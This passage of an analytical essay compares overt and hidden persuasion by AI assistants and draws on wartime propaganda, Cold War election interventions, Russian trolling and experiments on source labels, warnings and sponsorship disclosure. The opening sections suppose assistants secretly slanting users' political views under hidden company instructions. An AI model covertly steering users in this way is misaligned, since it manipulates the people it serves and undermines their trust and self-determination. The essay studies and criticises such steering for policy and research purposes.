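Open persuasion also risks concentrating power. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) warns that influence could pass to the companies that build and control persuasive AI, even if every campaign has equal access to it. Political consultants already have some power of this kind. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues mention an American digital strategy firm that said it would never work for a certain Dutch party. But a party can see such a refusal and complain or hire another firm, whereas users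 who do not know that their assistant is slanted have no reason to switch.

Competition limits the danger somewhat. A company can influence only its own users, and Finke and Casper's results suggest that rival assistants don't all lean the same way. Also, a tiny effect across a hundred million people adds up to a large one only if the effect on each person is above zero, which only measurement can establish.

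Susser and colleagues add that it matters what the hidden influence is about. People may tolerate some interference with their shopping, but democratic institutions are supposed to reflect decisions that citizens reached for themselves. On their view, hidden influence on what users think about rent caps is therefore worse than equally strong hidden influence on which kettle they buy.

### What exposure does to trust

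If one popular assistant turned out to be steering its users, people might stop trusting the others. As in the adviser example, listeners who cannot tell honest advisers from paid ones discount both. Someone might then ignore sound medical advice because of a scandal about housing policy. Openly partisan chatbots should do less damage of this kind, since users already expect a party's chatbot to favour the party.

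The premise is plausible, but Susser and colleagues support it only indirectly, by arguing that hidden influence defeats assumptions people normally rely on. Fransen and colleagues reviewed research that comes closer to testing it, in which distrust of deceptive advertisements spread to unrelated ones. A direct test would be to tell some people about steering by one company, and then measure how often they follow correct advice from another company's assistant.

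Some of the trust lost in a scandal over hidden steering would be trust that assistants never deserved. If such steering is common, people already trust assistants too much, and a scandal corrects this. It does harm only if people become more suspicious than the facts warrant.

Defenders of the industry can reply that the fear of losing customers deters companies from secretly steering users. If a company expects to gain £10 million from covertly favouring a policy and to lose £200 million in business if users find out, it should refrain if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 5%. Better auditing would raise that chance. But a company can always claim that the bias was accidental, and an owner with political ambitions may consider the influence worth the financial loss.

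The reply also conflicts with the premise it is meant to answer. Customers punish a company by moving to a competitor they trust more. If a scandal makes them distrust all assistants equally, they have no better one to move to, and the guilty company loses less. The deterrent therefore works well only if customers mostly blame the company responsible. Evidence from ordinary markets would be useful. Continued use during Velez and colleagues' trial is weak evidence, because the researchers paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week.

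### The case that overt persuasion is the greater danger

Hiding the purpose may remove a reason for people to resist, but it also rules out arguing at length, which seems to be the most effective method. An open campaign can have its chatbot do this, while a company with a secret aim cannot risk it. Simon reports that in the large British experiments, a conversation moved people 41% to 52% more than a static message did, depending on the model.

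Far more people can persuade openly than covertly, because hidden steering requires control over an assistant that people already use for something else. For an open campaign, The Star's *AI is getting dangerously good at political persuasion* (2025) estimates that a moderately resourced organisation could set up a persuasive chatbot in a few weeks, with computing costs of about US$50,000. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs between $48 and $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 using traditional methods. At those prices, a million dollars would win over roughly 13,000 to 21,000 voters instead of 10,000. That saving is useful but not revolutionary, and it most helps campaigns that already have a million dollars. Schneier on Security's *Defending against AI Lobbyists* similarly predicts that AI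 lobbying tools will mainly serve the rich, and recommends limits on campaign contributions.

Much of this activity is lawful, and some people want it to stay that way. FIRE, an American free-speech group, wants lawmakers to protect AI political speech, and criticises a Missouri official for using consumer-protection law against AI developers over politically sensitive answers. The same argument could also protect some covert persuasion, because an official investigating a slanted answer may not know whether anyone ordered the slant. The legal difference between open and hidden persuasion is therefore smaller than it first appears, at least in the United States.

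Persuaders who are open about their aim can also still mislead people about other things. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues imagine a politician whose advertisements promise Alice less immigration, and promise Bob a fight against discrimination towards immigrants without mentioning the immigration cuts. Both know they are looking at political advertising, and neither advertisement contains a lie. A campaign chatbot could do the same in conversation. A disclosure might even make the chatbot seem more authoritative. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, for example, told people on a card shown before the chat that the chatbot would present "facts, evidence, data points, and expert opinions".

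Knowing about a tactic may not be enough to resist it. Klenk imagines a marketing expert who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she nears thirty. She knows exactly how the targeting works and does her best to ignore the advertisements, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

The usual reply is that people can decline open persuasion, and many may do so when no researcher is paying them. Those who seek out a party's chatbot unpaid probably already lean towards the party. Hidden steering can reach people who would decline open persuasion, since they have come for help with something else. But being able to leave protects only those who do, and somebody who stays out of curiosity may still hear a misleading argument.

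Rivals can also answer or copy an open campaign. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues observe that the first party to adopt targeted advertising keeps its advantage only until its competitors catch up. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* acknowledges that persuasive AI might spread influence more widely as well as concentrate it. To reply, rivals need to know what the chatbot tells people, which is harder to find out when the conversations are private than when the message is on a poster. But anyone can visit a public campaign chatbot, pose as different people, and publish the differences in its answers. Opponents with little money may still struggle to reach the people who heard the original message.

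### Which premises evidence can settle

*DeliberationBench* (2026) separates three worries about AI influence: that it will tilt politics towards one side, that it will move people without regard to the truth, and that it will undermine their autonomy. Researchers can measure a political tilt and, on questions with known answers, whether people end up closer to the truth. Harm to autonomy is harder to measure because it depends both on how the influence worked and on a judgement about what people owe each other. Several of the premises above also combine a factual claim with a moral judgement.

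| Premise | What evidence could test | What remains a moral question |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence bypasses judgement and wrongs people | Whether users notice it, and whether it affects how they decide | Whether it wrongs them, and how much that matters if the effect is tiny |
| Opponents cannot rebut it | How often, and how soon, auditors find a secret instruction | None |
| One company can tilt millions of people | How many users see the steering, how far they move and in which direction | How much influence one company may rightly have |
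| Exposure damages honest assistants | Whether a scandal at one company makes people reject good advice from another | None |
| Overt persuasion is more forceful | How far people move, and how long they listen without pay | None |
| Anyone with money can persuade openly | The cost of each changed mind, and who pays it | Whether unequal spending is unfair |
| Overt persuasion can mislead despite a frank aim | How accurate its claims are, and what listeners believe afterwards | How far people who chose to listen are responsible for the result |
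| People can decline it and rivals can answer it | How many people refuse, and what happens when both sides campaign | Whether a chance to refuse is protection enough |

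## The historical record of signed and unsigned propaganda

Governments used open and hidden persuasion on whole populations long before chatbots, sometimes in the same war and on the same listeners. Their record bears on several of the factual premises above, including how soon opponents discover hidden persuasion and what happens after they do. The record is less complete for covert campaigns, because the people who ran them tried to leave no trace.

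### White, grey and black

White propaganda names its true source, and grey propaganda names no source. Black propaganda names a false source, often the people the propagandist wants to discredit.

Each kind had its supposed advantages. Listeners can compare a white broadcaster's reports with later events, so it can build a reputation. Only a known source can make a credible threat or promise. Grey propaganda avoids the suspicion that a known source attracts. *Foreign influencer operations* (Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly, 2026) suggests that social media influencers appeal to authoritarian governments partly for this reason, since the governments' official channels are seen as state media. Black propaganda lets a government spread stories that nobody would believe if the government told them openly. In an interview for the Ralph Bunche Institute's *Inside Jobs*, the political scientist Dov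 Levin explains that if a foreign power spread fake news openly, the local authorities would block its outlets and debunk its claims, or the public would ignore them.

The labels white, grey and black describe the source of a message, not its aim. An unsigned leaflet demanding a rent cap is grey but still overt persuasion, because anyone who reads it can see its aim.

### Britain's broadcasts to Germany

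During the Second World War, Britain addressed Germans both under its own name and under false ones. Listeners to the BBC's German Service knew they were hearing the enemy. The service gave them accurate news, partly to expose Nazi propaganda as lies.

A radio station built around a character called Der Chef ("the boss") hid both its source and its aim. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Germans who picked up its shortwave signal thought they were eavesdropping on a secret military organisation, but the British journalist Sefton Delmer had helped create the character. Delmer also ran Soldatensender Calais, which played excellent big-band music and slightly exaggerated the speed of Allied advances and the number of German casualties. He gave his staff the formula "Cover, dirt, cover, cover, dirt, cover, dirt" for mixing harmless material with damaging material, according to another article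 in Smithsonian Magazine.

Nobody knows how well either approach worked. The University of Exeter notes that it is impossible to be sure how many Germans listened to the BBC, although prisoners of war, who may have wanted to please their captors, said its programmes were popular. The BBC also tracked German newspaper articles and broadcasts that replied to its bulletins, and reports of people whom the regime punished for listening. All this is good evidence that the broadcasts had an audience and worried the authorities, but it doesn't show that they changed many minds, since a person willing to risk punishment to hear the BBC probably had doubts about the regime already. The evidence for the fake stations is no better. Ball (2024), in *The dirty war of Sefton Delmer*, warns that there is almost no real-world evidence about who won a propaganda war, and that everyone involved had years of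 practice at spinning the truth.

The BBC broadcast openly, so it had no secret to lose, but the German authorities knew whom to answer. Delmer thought that Der Chef's audience would have "shrunk to zero" if listeners had seen where the recordings took place. That is a guess, but a plausible one, because Der Chef's appeal lay in seeming to be an insider. Exposure would probably have hurt Soldatensender Calais less, because its music would have sounded just as good if listeners had known it came from the British.

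### Radio Free Europe and the CIA

Radio Free Europe, an American station that began broadcasting to communist Eastern Europe in 1950, hid less than Der Chef did. It presented itself as a private organisation funded by donations from the American public, while the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) secretly paid most of its costs. But its programmes made its opposition to communist rule obvious, so it was overt persuasion with a concealed sponsor.

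American press reports linked the station to the CIA in 1967, and Senator Clifford Case publicly confirmed the link in 1971. Some senators wanted to close it, but Congress decided to fund it openly, and the station outlasted the Cold War. Exposure led to a political fight in Washington, but the station could keep broadcasting to an audience that had always known what it stood for.

The station's researchers estimated its audience largely by interviewing East Europeans who were travelling in the West. These travellers were unlikely to be representative of people who stayed at home, so the researchers might have missed a modest loss of listeners or trust after 1971. Still, the contrast with Der Chef suggests that audiences forgive a station more easily for hiding who funds it than for hiding its purpose.

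### The Soviet story about AIDS

In July 1983 the Indian newspaper *Patriot*, which the Soviet security service (KGB) used to spread disinformation, printed an anonymous letter from a supposed American scientist. The letter claimed that the American military had created AIDS through experiments at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and that similar work in Pakistan might bring the disease to India. East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023) reports that the story did not get the reaction its planners wanted, and that they waited two years before trying again.

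The Wilson Center's *Operation "Denver"* reconstructs the second attempt from files in the Bulgarian archives. In September 1985 the KGB asked Bulgarian intelligence to help spread the story, citing "facts" from the Indian press, namely the letter in *Patriot*. East Germany's security service, the Stasi, joined in and promoted the work of Jakob Segal, a biologist in East Berlin who argued that AIDS came from an American laboratory. A brochure containing his study circulated at a summit of non-aligned countries in Zimbabwe in 1986. Segal wrote under his own name, but readers of the brochure could not see which governments were promoting him or why.

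In 1987 the KGB told the Bulgarians that their joint effort had spread the story widely and that Segal's writings had drawn a considerable response in Africa. If the KGB was telling its allies the truth, many people encountered the story, but this doesn't show how many believed it. Other theories blaming the American government for AIDS were already circulating in 1983, so the KGB was not responsible for everyone who came to hold such a view. It did popularise the Fort Detrick detail, so the Wilson Center uses that detail to trace KGB influence.

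The campaign may have done a lot of harm for each person it persuaded. The Wilson Center quotes Nicoli Nattrass, who studied AIDS conspiracy theories, as saying that research in the United States and South Africa links such beliefs to risky sex, missed HIV tests and failure to keep up treatment. These are correlations, and people who distrust doctors for other reasons may be quicker to believe the story. But if even a small part of the link is causal, a campaign that persuaded few people could still have led to deaths.

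Russia's foreign intelligence service admitted the KGB's role in 1992, after the Soviet Union had ceased to exist, so the admission did little damage to those responsible. The French edition of the Russian state outlet Sputnik was still citing Segal's thesis in 2018. By then many people were repeating the claim sincerely, and exposing its original source gave them no particular reason to stop. Exposure did constrain Russian outlets slightly. The Wilson Center observes that since the admission they have tended to recycle the plot with another disease, such as Ebola in 2014, instead of repeating a claim that their own government had disowned.

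### Overt and covert interventions in elections

None of these cases has a comparison group. Levin (2016), in *When the Great Power Gets a Vote*, tried to supply one by comparing elections in which a great power intervened with elections in which none did. He counted 938 competitive national elections for an executive in 148 countries between 1946 and 2000. The United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) intervened 117 times, in about one election in nine. An update through 2014 puts the figure at one in eight.

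Levin called an intervention overt if the average voter knew about at least some of the significant acts and their purpose. He called it covert if all the significant acts were secret, or if voters did not know the acts were connected to the election. Nearly two-thirds of the interventions were covert. Typical methods of intervention included secret campaign money, forged documents and public threats to cut off aid.

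Levin then added a variable for foreign help to a standard statistical model that predicts the incumbent's share of the vote from economic growth, the previous result and similar factors. Across the 698 elections with enough data, the side that received help gained an average of about 3 percentage points. A swing of that size from the winner to the loser would have reversed 7 of the 14 American presidential elections since 1960. Overt interventions added about 5.4 points and covert ones about 2.3.

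| Version of Levin's analysis | Overt gain (points) | Covert gain (points) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 5.4 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Without covert cases exposed before the vote | 5.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Counting mixed cases as overt | 4.4 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Only closely matched elections | 5.3 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Matched elections, second voting model | 6.9 | 2.8 | 4.0 |

Overt interventions have the larger estimated effect in all five rows, but the rows all draw on the same set of elections, and the estimates are rough. In the main model, the 95% range for covert interventions is about −0.5 to 5 points, so they may have had no effect. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the range for the difference between them is about −2 to 8 points. The data are therefore some evidence that overt interventions work better, but the two kinds may work equally well.

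Levin gives two main reasons why overt intervention should work better than covert intervention. A government that needs to be able to deny its involvement can give only limited help, which may be too little. An open intervener can also address voters directly. In 2009, for example, the United States publicly warned Lebanese voters that its aid depended on the result, a kind of threat that can work only if voters hear it.

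His account of how governments choose between the two methods complicates the comparison. A government that intervenes usually works closely with the local party it is helping, and that party knows whether voters would resent foreign support. In West Germany in 1953, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer pressed the Americans to help him openly. In Thailand in 1969, the side the Americans backed insisted on secrecy because a leak would "destroy them". Overt help therefore goes mostly to places that welcome it, and covert help to places where open support would backfire. Any difference in their average results may partly reflect where each method was used rather than how well it works.

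Levin's matched samples reduce this problem by pairing elections held under similar conditions, such as economic growth, but they cannot match what a party privately knew about its voters. According to a Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) review of his later book, it is extremely difficult to separate the effect of an intervention from everything else that influences a vote.

Much of what Levin counts as overt intervention is closer to threats and bribes than to persuasion, and this is the most important limit on applying the findings to AI assistants. When a great power says it will stop aid if the wrong party wins, voters learn about a real consequence that the country itself created. The finding that overt intervention wins more votes therefore partly reflects the country's money and power, whereas a party's campaign chatbot cannot threaten to withdraw aid.

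Covert interventions moved fewer votes than overt ones, but they may have done more lasting damage. Levin told the Ralph Bunche Institute that, in his later research, interventions often raised the risk that democracy in the target country would erode or break down, especially when they were covert. He suggests that politicians who are good at keeping such secrets tend to be poor democrats, and that secret money encourages corruption. He also found more domestic terrorism after successful interventions, and thinks that exposure of an intervention feeds the belief that a country's leaders are foreign puppets.

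### Russia's campaign on Twitter in 2016

Before the 2016 American election, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company with close links to the state, spread black propaganda through social media accounts that posed as ordinary Americans. Researchers later obtained unusually good data on who received it. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) studied 1,496 Americans who had answered surveys in April and October 2016 and agreed to share their Twitter account details. The researchers collected about 1.2 billion posts from all the accounts these people followed, and used Twitter's list of Russian accounts to find the campaign's messages.

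The Russian campaign's reach was wide but uneven. Extrapolating from the sample, Eady and colleagues estimate that 32 million Americans may have received at least one Russian post in the eight months before the election, mostly because someone they followed had shared it. Yet 1% of the respondents, or about 15 people, accounted for 70% of exposures. Strong Republicans, most of whom already favoured Donald Trump, received roughly nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats and independents did. In the last month before the election, the average respondent received about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

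Eady and colleagues then checked whether people who received more Russian posts changed their views differently from others between the two surveys. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and people's opinions on eight election issues, how far apart they thought the candidates were, or how they voted. Their central estimate was that exposure lowered the vote for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% range from a 1.15-point loss to a 0.78-point gain.

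These results make a large effect unlikely but don't rule out a small one. For opinions and perceived polarisation, the study could generally rule out only effects above 0.2 SD, so it would have missed an effect as small as the one Velez and colleagues found for hidden steering. Trump won Wisconsin by only 0.77 points, so a shift near the top of the estimated range could have mattered there, although Hillary Clinton would also have needed several other states to win the election. The data show which posts appeared in people's feeds, but not which ones they read. Because the heavily exposed group was so small and so Republican, the study also provides little evidence about how the same posts would have affected undecided voters.

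Other researchers have reached different conclusions about the same campaign. *Analyzing Twitter Users' Behavior Before and After Contact* (2020) found that users behaved differently after Internet Research Agency accounts contacted them, whereas an earlier survey of 1,239 Twitter users by Bail and colleagues found no sign of changed opinions. A before-and-after change is weak evidence on its own that the contact had an effect, since the trolls may have contacted people who were already becoming more politically active.

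Almond, Du and Vogel (2022), in *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*, made a cleverer comparison, between Russian public holidays and other days. The trolls posted about a third less on the holidays, which have no other obvious connection with American politics. On those days the Democrats' chance of winning, as implied by prices on an American betting market, rose by about one percentage point. The researchers take this as evidence that the trolling helped Trump. However, the result depends on only 15 holidays, and they found no similar effect on early odds for the 2020 election. Betting prices also reflect what traders expect, so a quiet day on Twitter could have moved the odds by changing the traders' mood, without affecting how anyone voted.

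Russia's other covert operation that year, the leaking of hacked documents, may have been more effective. Levin said in the HKU Bulletin's *When Foreign Governments Meddle in Elections* that people who looked at the documents on WikiLeaks were more likely to vote for Trump, and that the swing was large enough to decide the election. That conclusion is hard to accept on survey evidence alone, because people who went looking for damaging material about Clinton may already have disliked her. But the operation had an advantage that the trolls lacked, because news organisations and voters could discuss the documents at length while Russia's part in obtaining them stayed in dispute.

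Eady and colleagues suggest that the Twitter campaign may have had its largest effect after it was discovered, by convincing Americans that it had succeeded and so feeding doubts about whether the election was legitimate. This is conjecture, but it fits the argument that exposing hidden influence can damage trust well beyond the people it reached. If it is right, people who exaggerate a covert campaign's influence can add to that damage.

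Newer evidence suggests that findings about anonymous posts on Twitter may not apply to other formats. Incerti and colleagues built a copy of the video app TikTok and recruited about 8,600 Americans to spend four minutes on it. Videos by pro-China influencers made people more favourable towards China, while videos from Chinese state media made them less favourable. The influencers also reached more people on the real TikTok, where about 10% of their videos passed 2.5 million views, compared with 5% of state media videos.

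The experiment cannot show whether leaving off the signature makes propaganda work. The influencers made different videos from the state broadcasters, many of them may have just been earning money from a popular subject, and everyone in the experiment knew beforehand that some videos might come from the Chinese government. Only experiments that change the label on the same piece of state media can isolate the effect of the signature. Earlier studies that Incerti and colleagues cite had also found Chinese state television quite persuasive, mostly among people who would not have chosen to watch it.

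### Which campaigns enter the record

Historians know only about the covert campaigns that somebody exposed, and exposure may depend on whether the campaign worked. Suppose governments run 100 covert campaigns and half of them work. If historians learn of 60% of the failures but only 20% of the successes, they will know of 40 campaigns, 10 of which worked. They will estimate a success rate of 25% instead of the true 50%.

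The records can also overstate what covert propaganda achieved, because many come from people with a reason to boast. The Stasi's Wolfgang Mutz told his Bulgarian colleagues that his service had drawn Segal to the subject of AIDS, but Segal always maintained that he had started on his own. The files that might settle the matter are gone, along with about 90% of the records of East Germany's foreign intelligence service. Even harmless details in former officers' recollections can be wrong. The AIDS campaign appears as "Denver" in the surviving documents, but almost everyone now calls it "Infektion", a name that came from an officer whose department was not directly involved.

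Levin took more care over this problem than most. He stopped his data at 2000 to give secrets time to come out, and studied the United States and the Soviet Union because their secrets had leaked outside either government's control. A defector smuggled summaries of KGB files to the West, American congressional committees investigated the CIA, and a former CIA officer described a failed operation in Indonesia in an unauthorised memoir. A copied archive includes failures as well as successes, so it is less distorted than memoirs or official histories, but it omits anything that was never written down.

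States also have reasons for secrecy that have little to do with persuasion. The Thai politicians wanted secrecy to protect themselves. Radio Free Europe posed as a private organization, which let the US government disown broadcasts that might have embarrassed it. We therefore can't conclude from governments' frequent use of covert methods that these methods persuade better, or from the methods' modest results that concealment itself weakens a message.

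### What applies to an AI assistant

Secrecy limits the size of an influence effort, and this is the historical lesson that applies best to AI assistants. The covert interveners Levin studied had to limit their help, much as a company with a secret aim has to limit how often its assistant makes remarks that serve it. Delmer's formula is also relevant because an assistant's ordinary answers give it far more "cover" than any radio station could produce.

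The comparison between Radio Free Europe and Der Chef also seems to apply to AI assistants, though it rests on only two stations. Many users of an openly partisan chatbot would probably not care much if they learned it had an undisclosed donor, since they already knew which side it was on. Users of a general assistant who discovered that it had been arguing against their views would lose their reason to trust it. They might still use it for recipes, as some Germans might have kept listening to Soldatensender Calais for the music.

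The historical cases are most misleading about reach. Propagandists had to find an audience, and often found one that already agreed with them. Russian posts went mainly to strong Republicans, and the BBC reached Germans who were prepared to break the law to listen. People don't usually consult an assistant to hear political views, so one with hidden instructions can reach supporters, opponents and the undecided. Its remarks are also part of an answer the user asked for, instead of competing with 140 other political posts a day. That might make each remark more persuasive, but none of the historical evidence tests this.

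Levin doubts that AI will make foreign meddling more common. In his view, producing fake news was never the difficult part, and AI doesn't solve the problem of knowing which stories change votes. This is a fair point about a foreign power guessing at another country's politics. It applies less to a company that runs a popular assistant, because the company could try different remarks on different users and see how they respond.

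The same technical control makes an assistant easier to study than a wartime radio station. Researchers can give the hidden instruction to some users and withhold it from others, while historians cannot find out what Germans would have thought without Der Chef. Outside auditors also don't have to wait for a defector, although they cannot listen to other people's conversations the way anyone could listen to a broadcast.

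## Experiments on source labels, warnings and sponsorship notices before chatbots

By the early 1950s, psychologists were testing how much a source's name matters by giving different readers the same text under different names.

### Trusted and distrusted sources

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, had students in a history course at Yale read four short articles on topics then in dispute. Two ended with the name of a source that most of the class trusted, and two with one that most distrusted. One article discussed whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. Some students read it attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class had rated trustworthy. Others read the same text attributed to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% had rated trustworthy.

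The students had given their opinions five days earlier, in what looked like an unrelated national survey, and gave them again straight after reading and four weeks later. The main analysis covers the 61 students who attended all three times. Straight after reading, opinion had moved towards the article's position in a net 23.0% of cases (moves towards it minus moves away) when the source was trusted and 6.6% when it was distrusted. The named source made little difference to how well students learned the facts, with averages of 3.4 and 3.3 correct answers out of four.

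The effect varied by topic. The submarine article produced a net change of 36% under Oppenheimer's name and none under *Pravda*'s. On the future of cinemas, a gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine, though the difference amounts to one student. Hovland and Weiss had no group that read the articles without a name, so they could not tell whether a bad name lowered acceptance or a good one raised it. A name like *Pravda* also carries a reputation for incompetence and hostility, as well as for having an agenda. The experiment shows that people discount sources they already distrust, which is not quite the same as discounting a trusted source after learning it has a motive.

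### How the discount fades

After four weeks the trusted sources had lost their advantage. Their net effect had fallen to about 12%, while that of the distrusted sources had risen to about 14%. Psychologists call such a delayed rise the sleeper effect. The obvious explanation is that people remember an argument but forget its source. Among students who had initially disagreed with a distrusted source, 93% could name it straight after reading, but only 55% could four weeks later. Hovland and Weiss thought that readers didn't have to forget the source completely, and that it was enough for them to stop thinking of *Pravda* when the subject of submarines came up.

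Later researchers had trouble reproducing the effect, and some advised giving up on it. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined 72 data sets to see when it occurs. On average, people who had a reason to distrust a message agreed with it 0.08 SD more at the later measurement than at the first. But people who had seen no message shifted by the same amount, so the average is not evidence that distrusted messages become more persuasive over time. Agreement with messages from trusted sources fell by 0.21 SD, which is the main reason the gap between trusted and distrusted sources narrowed.

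Distrusted messages did become more persuasive over time when readers learned the reason for distrust after the message and had been able and motivated to think about the message. The table gives the average change in agreement over time, in standard deviations.

| Readers | Reason for distrust came before the message | Reason for distrust came after the message |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the message once | 0.00 | 0.11 |
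| Saw the message more than once | −0.06 | 0.24 |
| Knew little or a moderate amount about the topic | −0.06 | 0.05 |
| Knew a lot about the topic | 0.02 | 0.25 |

One explanation is that people remember arguments longer than a warning that comes after them. Someone who reads a convincing case and then learns that it is unreliable may therefore reject its conclusion only temporarily. In one experiment in the meta-analysis, people read an article in favour of a four-day working week and then a note disowning it. The note completely cancelled the article's effect at first, but agreement had risen by 0.44 SD by the later measurement. In a second experiment by the same team, no more than 6% of readers in any group could recall the note when asked later.

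This matters for covert persuasion because users learn of it only after they have received the message. Users who learn in June that their assistant was slanting its answers in March are like the people who read the disclaimer after the message. They may reject what the assistant told them, then drift back towards it by autumn. The effect should be weaker for a passing remark than for a long argument, since it depends on people having thought about the message. Most of the evidence comes from American students reading short texts, and the typical group given a reason for distrust had only 27 members.

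Giving people a reason to distrust a message can reduce its effect, but usually doesn't eliminate it. Immediately after the message, people with a reason to distrust it still agreed with it 0.19 standard deviations more than people who had not seen it.

### Warnings before the message

*Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined experiments that warned people of a message they would disagree with, no more than 15 minutes before they received it. Across 17 studies, warned people were 0.38 standard deviations less persuaded than people who received the same message without a warning. If opinions on a rent cap have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, that is a difference of about 9.5 points.

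The benefit of a warning depended heavily on whether the topic mattered to the listener. Several of the studies told students that their university was planning something unwelcome, such as a compulsory final examination, either very soon or some years later. The warning reduced persuasion by 0.92 SD when people had an immediate stake, but made no difference (0.01 SD) when they did not. The larger figure is very rough because it averages six comparisons with 10 to 22 people in each group, and their results ranged from 0.17 to 2.70 SD. The direction of the effect is therefore more believable than its size. A tenant facing a rent increase would probably benefit more than a homeowner from a warning about a chatbot campaigning on rents.

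Warnings seem to work by making people think of objections. When researchers gave participants another task between the warning and the message, the warning lost its effect. When participants instead spent that time writing down their thoughts, they resisted strongly (0.64 SD), though that figure comes from only three studies. Reactance, the urge to resist pressure, explains the results less well. It predicts that warnings of an intent to persuade will produce the most resistance, but warnings that gave only the topic and position worked just as well.

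These results also qualify the earlier point that warnings work better when people have time to prepare. Wood and Quinn cite a meta-analysis of 12 studies in which a delay between the warning and the message made no difference. A delay probably helps only people who spend it thinking about the topic. Someone who dismisses a notice and starts typing a question about moving house is more like the distracted participants.

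A warning can also briefly have the opposite effect. In 20 studies that measured opinions after the warning but before the message, people had already moved 0.37 SD towards the position they were about to hear. The shift was 0.71 SD when they expected an expert, and absent when they expected someone like themselves. Wood and Quinn suggest that people who expect to lose an argument concede early to avoid feeling gullible. The concession is shallow and largely disappeared when the experimenters said the message had been cancelled. Researchers who test a chatbot's warning label by asking for opinions before the chat begins could therefore wrongly conclude that the label backfires.

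### Sponsored articles that readers take for news

Researchers in the forewarning experiments made sure that people received the warning, but publishers cannot make sure that readers notice an advertising label. The problem is greatest with native advertising, which imitates the articles around it and often carries only a small label marking it as paid content.

Wojdynski and Evans (2016), in *Going Native*, gave 242 people two online stories, one of which was an advertisement quoting an executive of an invented company. They varied the wording of the label and put it at the top, middle or bottom of the page. According to the University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize*, only 17 of the 242 readers (7%) identified the advertisement. Readers were seven times as likely to identify it when the label used plain terms such as "advertising"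 as when it said "brand voice" or "presented by".

A second experiment tracked readers' eyes. When the label was at the top of the page, 40% of readers looked at it, compared with 90% when it was in the middle and 60% when it was at the bottom. Only 17% of readers recognised the article as advertising. If the three groups were about the same size, about 63% of readers looked at the label, and at most slightly more than a quarter of those recognised the article as advertising.

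Boston University's *Content Confusion in an Era of Fake News* describes an experiment in which explicit wording in a prominent format, such as heavier type and a red box, made readers significantly more likely to recognise native advertising. But effective labels often hurt the companies that design them. Wojdynski and Evans found that readers who recognised the advertisement generally gave more negative evaluations. Amazeen and Muddiman, in *Saving Media or Trading on Trust?*, found that native advertising damaged the credibility of the news publishers that carried it, and damaged online publishers more than long-established ones. An AI company that has to disclose a sponsor would have the same reason to choose a faint label and a phrase like "presented by".

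The damage to publishers shows that people blame the outlet as well as the advertiser, so an AI company could not count on its sponsor taking all the blame. Whether exposure would also hurt honest assistants remains open, because the damage doesn't show that readers trusted uninvolved publishers less.

Boerman and Van Reijmersdal, in *Informing consumers about 'hidden' advertising*, reviewed 21 studies and reached a similar view of labels. Few people notice them, but those who do start to use their persuasion knowledge. Noticing a label can also have the unintended effect of making people remember the brand better. The studies had mixed results on whether disclosure changes people's opinion of the brand or their intention to buy it.

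*A meta-analysis of the effects of disclosing sponsored content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020), a larger review that combined 57 data sets from 61 papers, had a clearer result on opinions of the brand. Disclosure made people more likely to recognise sponsored content and more resistant to it. It also lowered their opinion of the brand and the source, and made the content seem less credible. Sponsor disclosure therefore reduces persuasion on average, but the average includes everyone who had a label on the page, so it can hide a large effect on a few people. For example, if recognising an advertisement lowers someone's rating of a brand by 10 points and 17% of readers recognise it, the average rating falls by less than 2 points.

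### Russian state media with the funder named

Readers of sponsored commercial articles may care who paid for them because the payment is the main problem, but a political argument can be convincing whoever sponsors it. In *Questioning More*, Carter and Carter (2021) showed Americans material from RT, the Russian state broadcaster once called Russia Today. The material made them 10 to 20 percentage points more likely to want the United States to withdraw from its role as a cooperative global leader. The effect appeared among supporters of both parties and persisted when the researchers disclosed that the Russian government finances RT.

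RT did not improve participants' opinion of the Russian government, which may explain why naming the funder had so little effect. A reader can think badly of Russia and still agree that American leadership costs too much. Some participants may also have already known about the funding. The disclosure told participants only that the Russian government funds RT, not that its coverage was meant to make Americans lose interest in their alliances.

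Labels on state media have worked in other circumstances. YouTube, Facebook and Twitter all introduced notices identifying outlets with links to a government. *State Media Warning Labels Can Counteract the Effects of Foreign Misinformation* (Nassetta and Gross, 2020) tested them on RT content containing misinformation about an American election. The labels reduced the misinformation's effect, but only when they were too prominent to miss. The two experiments are compatible. A source's reputation probably matters more when readers must take a factual claim on trust than when they weigh an opinion about foreign policy, though neither study tested that difference directly.

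### Advisers who exaggerate after disclosing a conflict

All these experiments hold the message fixed and change what people know about it. In real life, the persuader can also react to the disclosure. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment that allowed for this. Some participants, the estimators, guessed the value of coins in jars that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each received advice from another participant, who had a much better view. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when their estimator was accurate, while others earned more when their estimator guessed high.

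| What the adviser was paid for | What the estimator knew | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | No conflict to disclose | About $16 | About $14 |
| A high estimate | Nothing about the conflict | About $20 | About $17 |
| A high estimate | The conflict | About $24 | About $18 |

Estimators who knew about the conflict guessed about $6 below the advice, compared with $3 when the conflict was secret. But their advisers had raised the advice by $4, which more than offset the extra discount. The estimates ended up further from those made with unconflicted advice, and the estimators earned less than when the conflict was secret.

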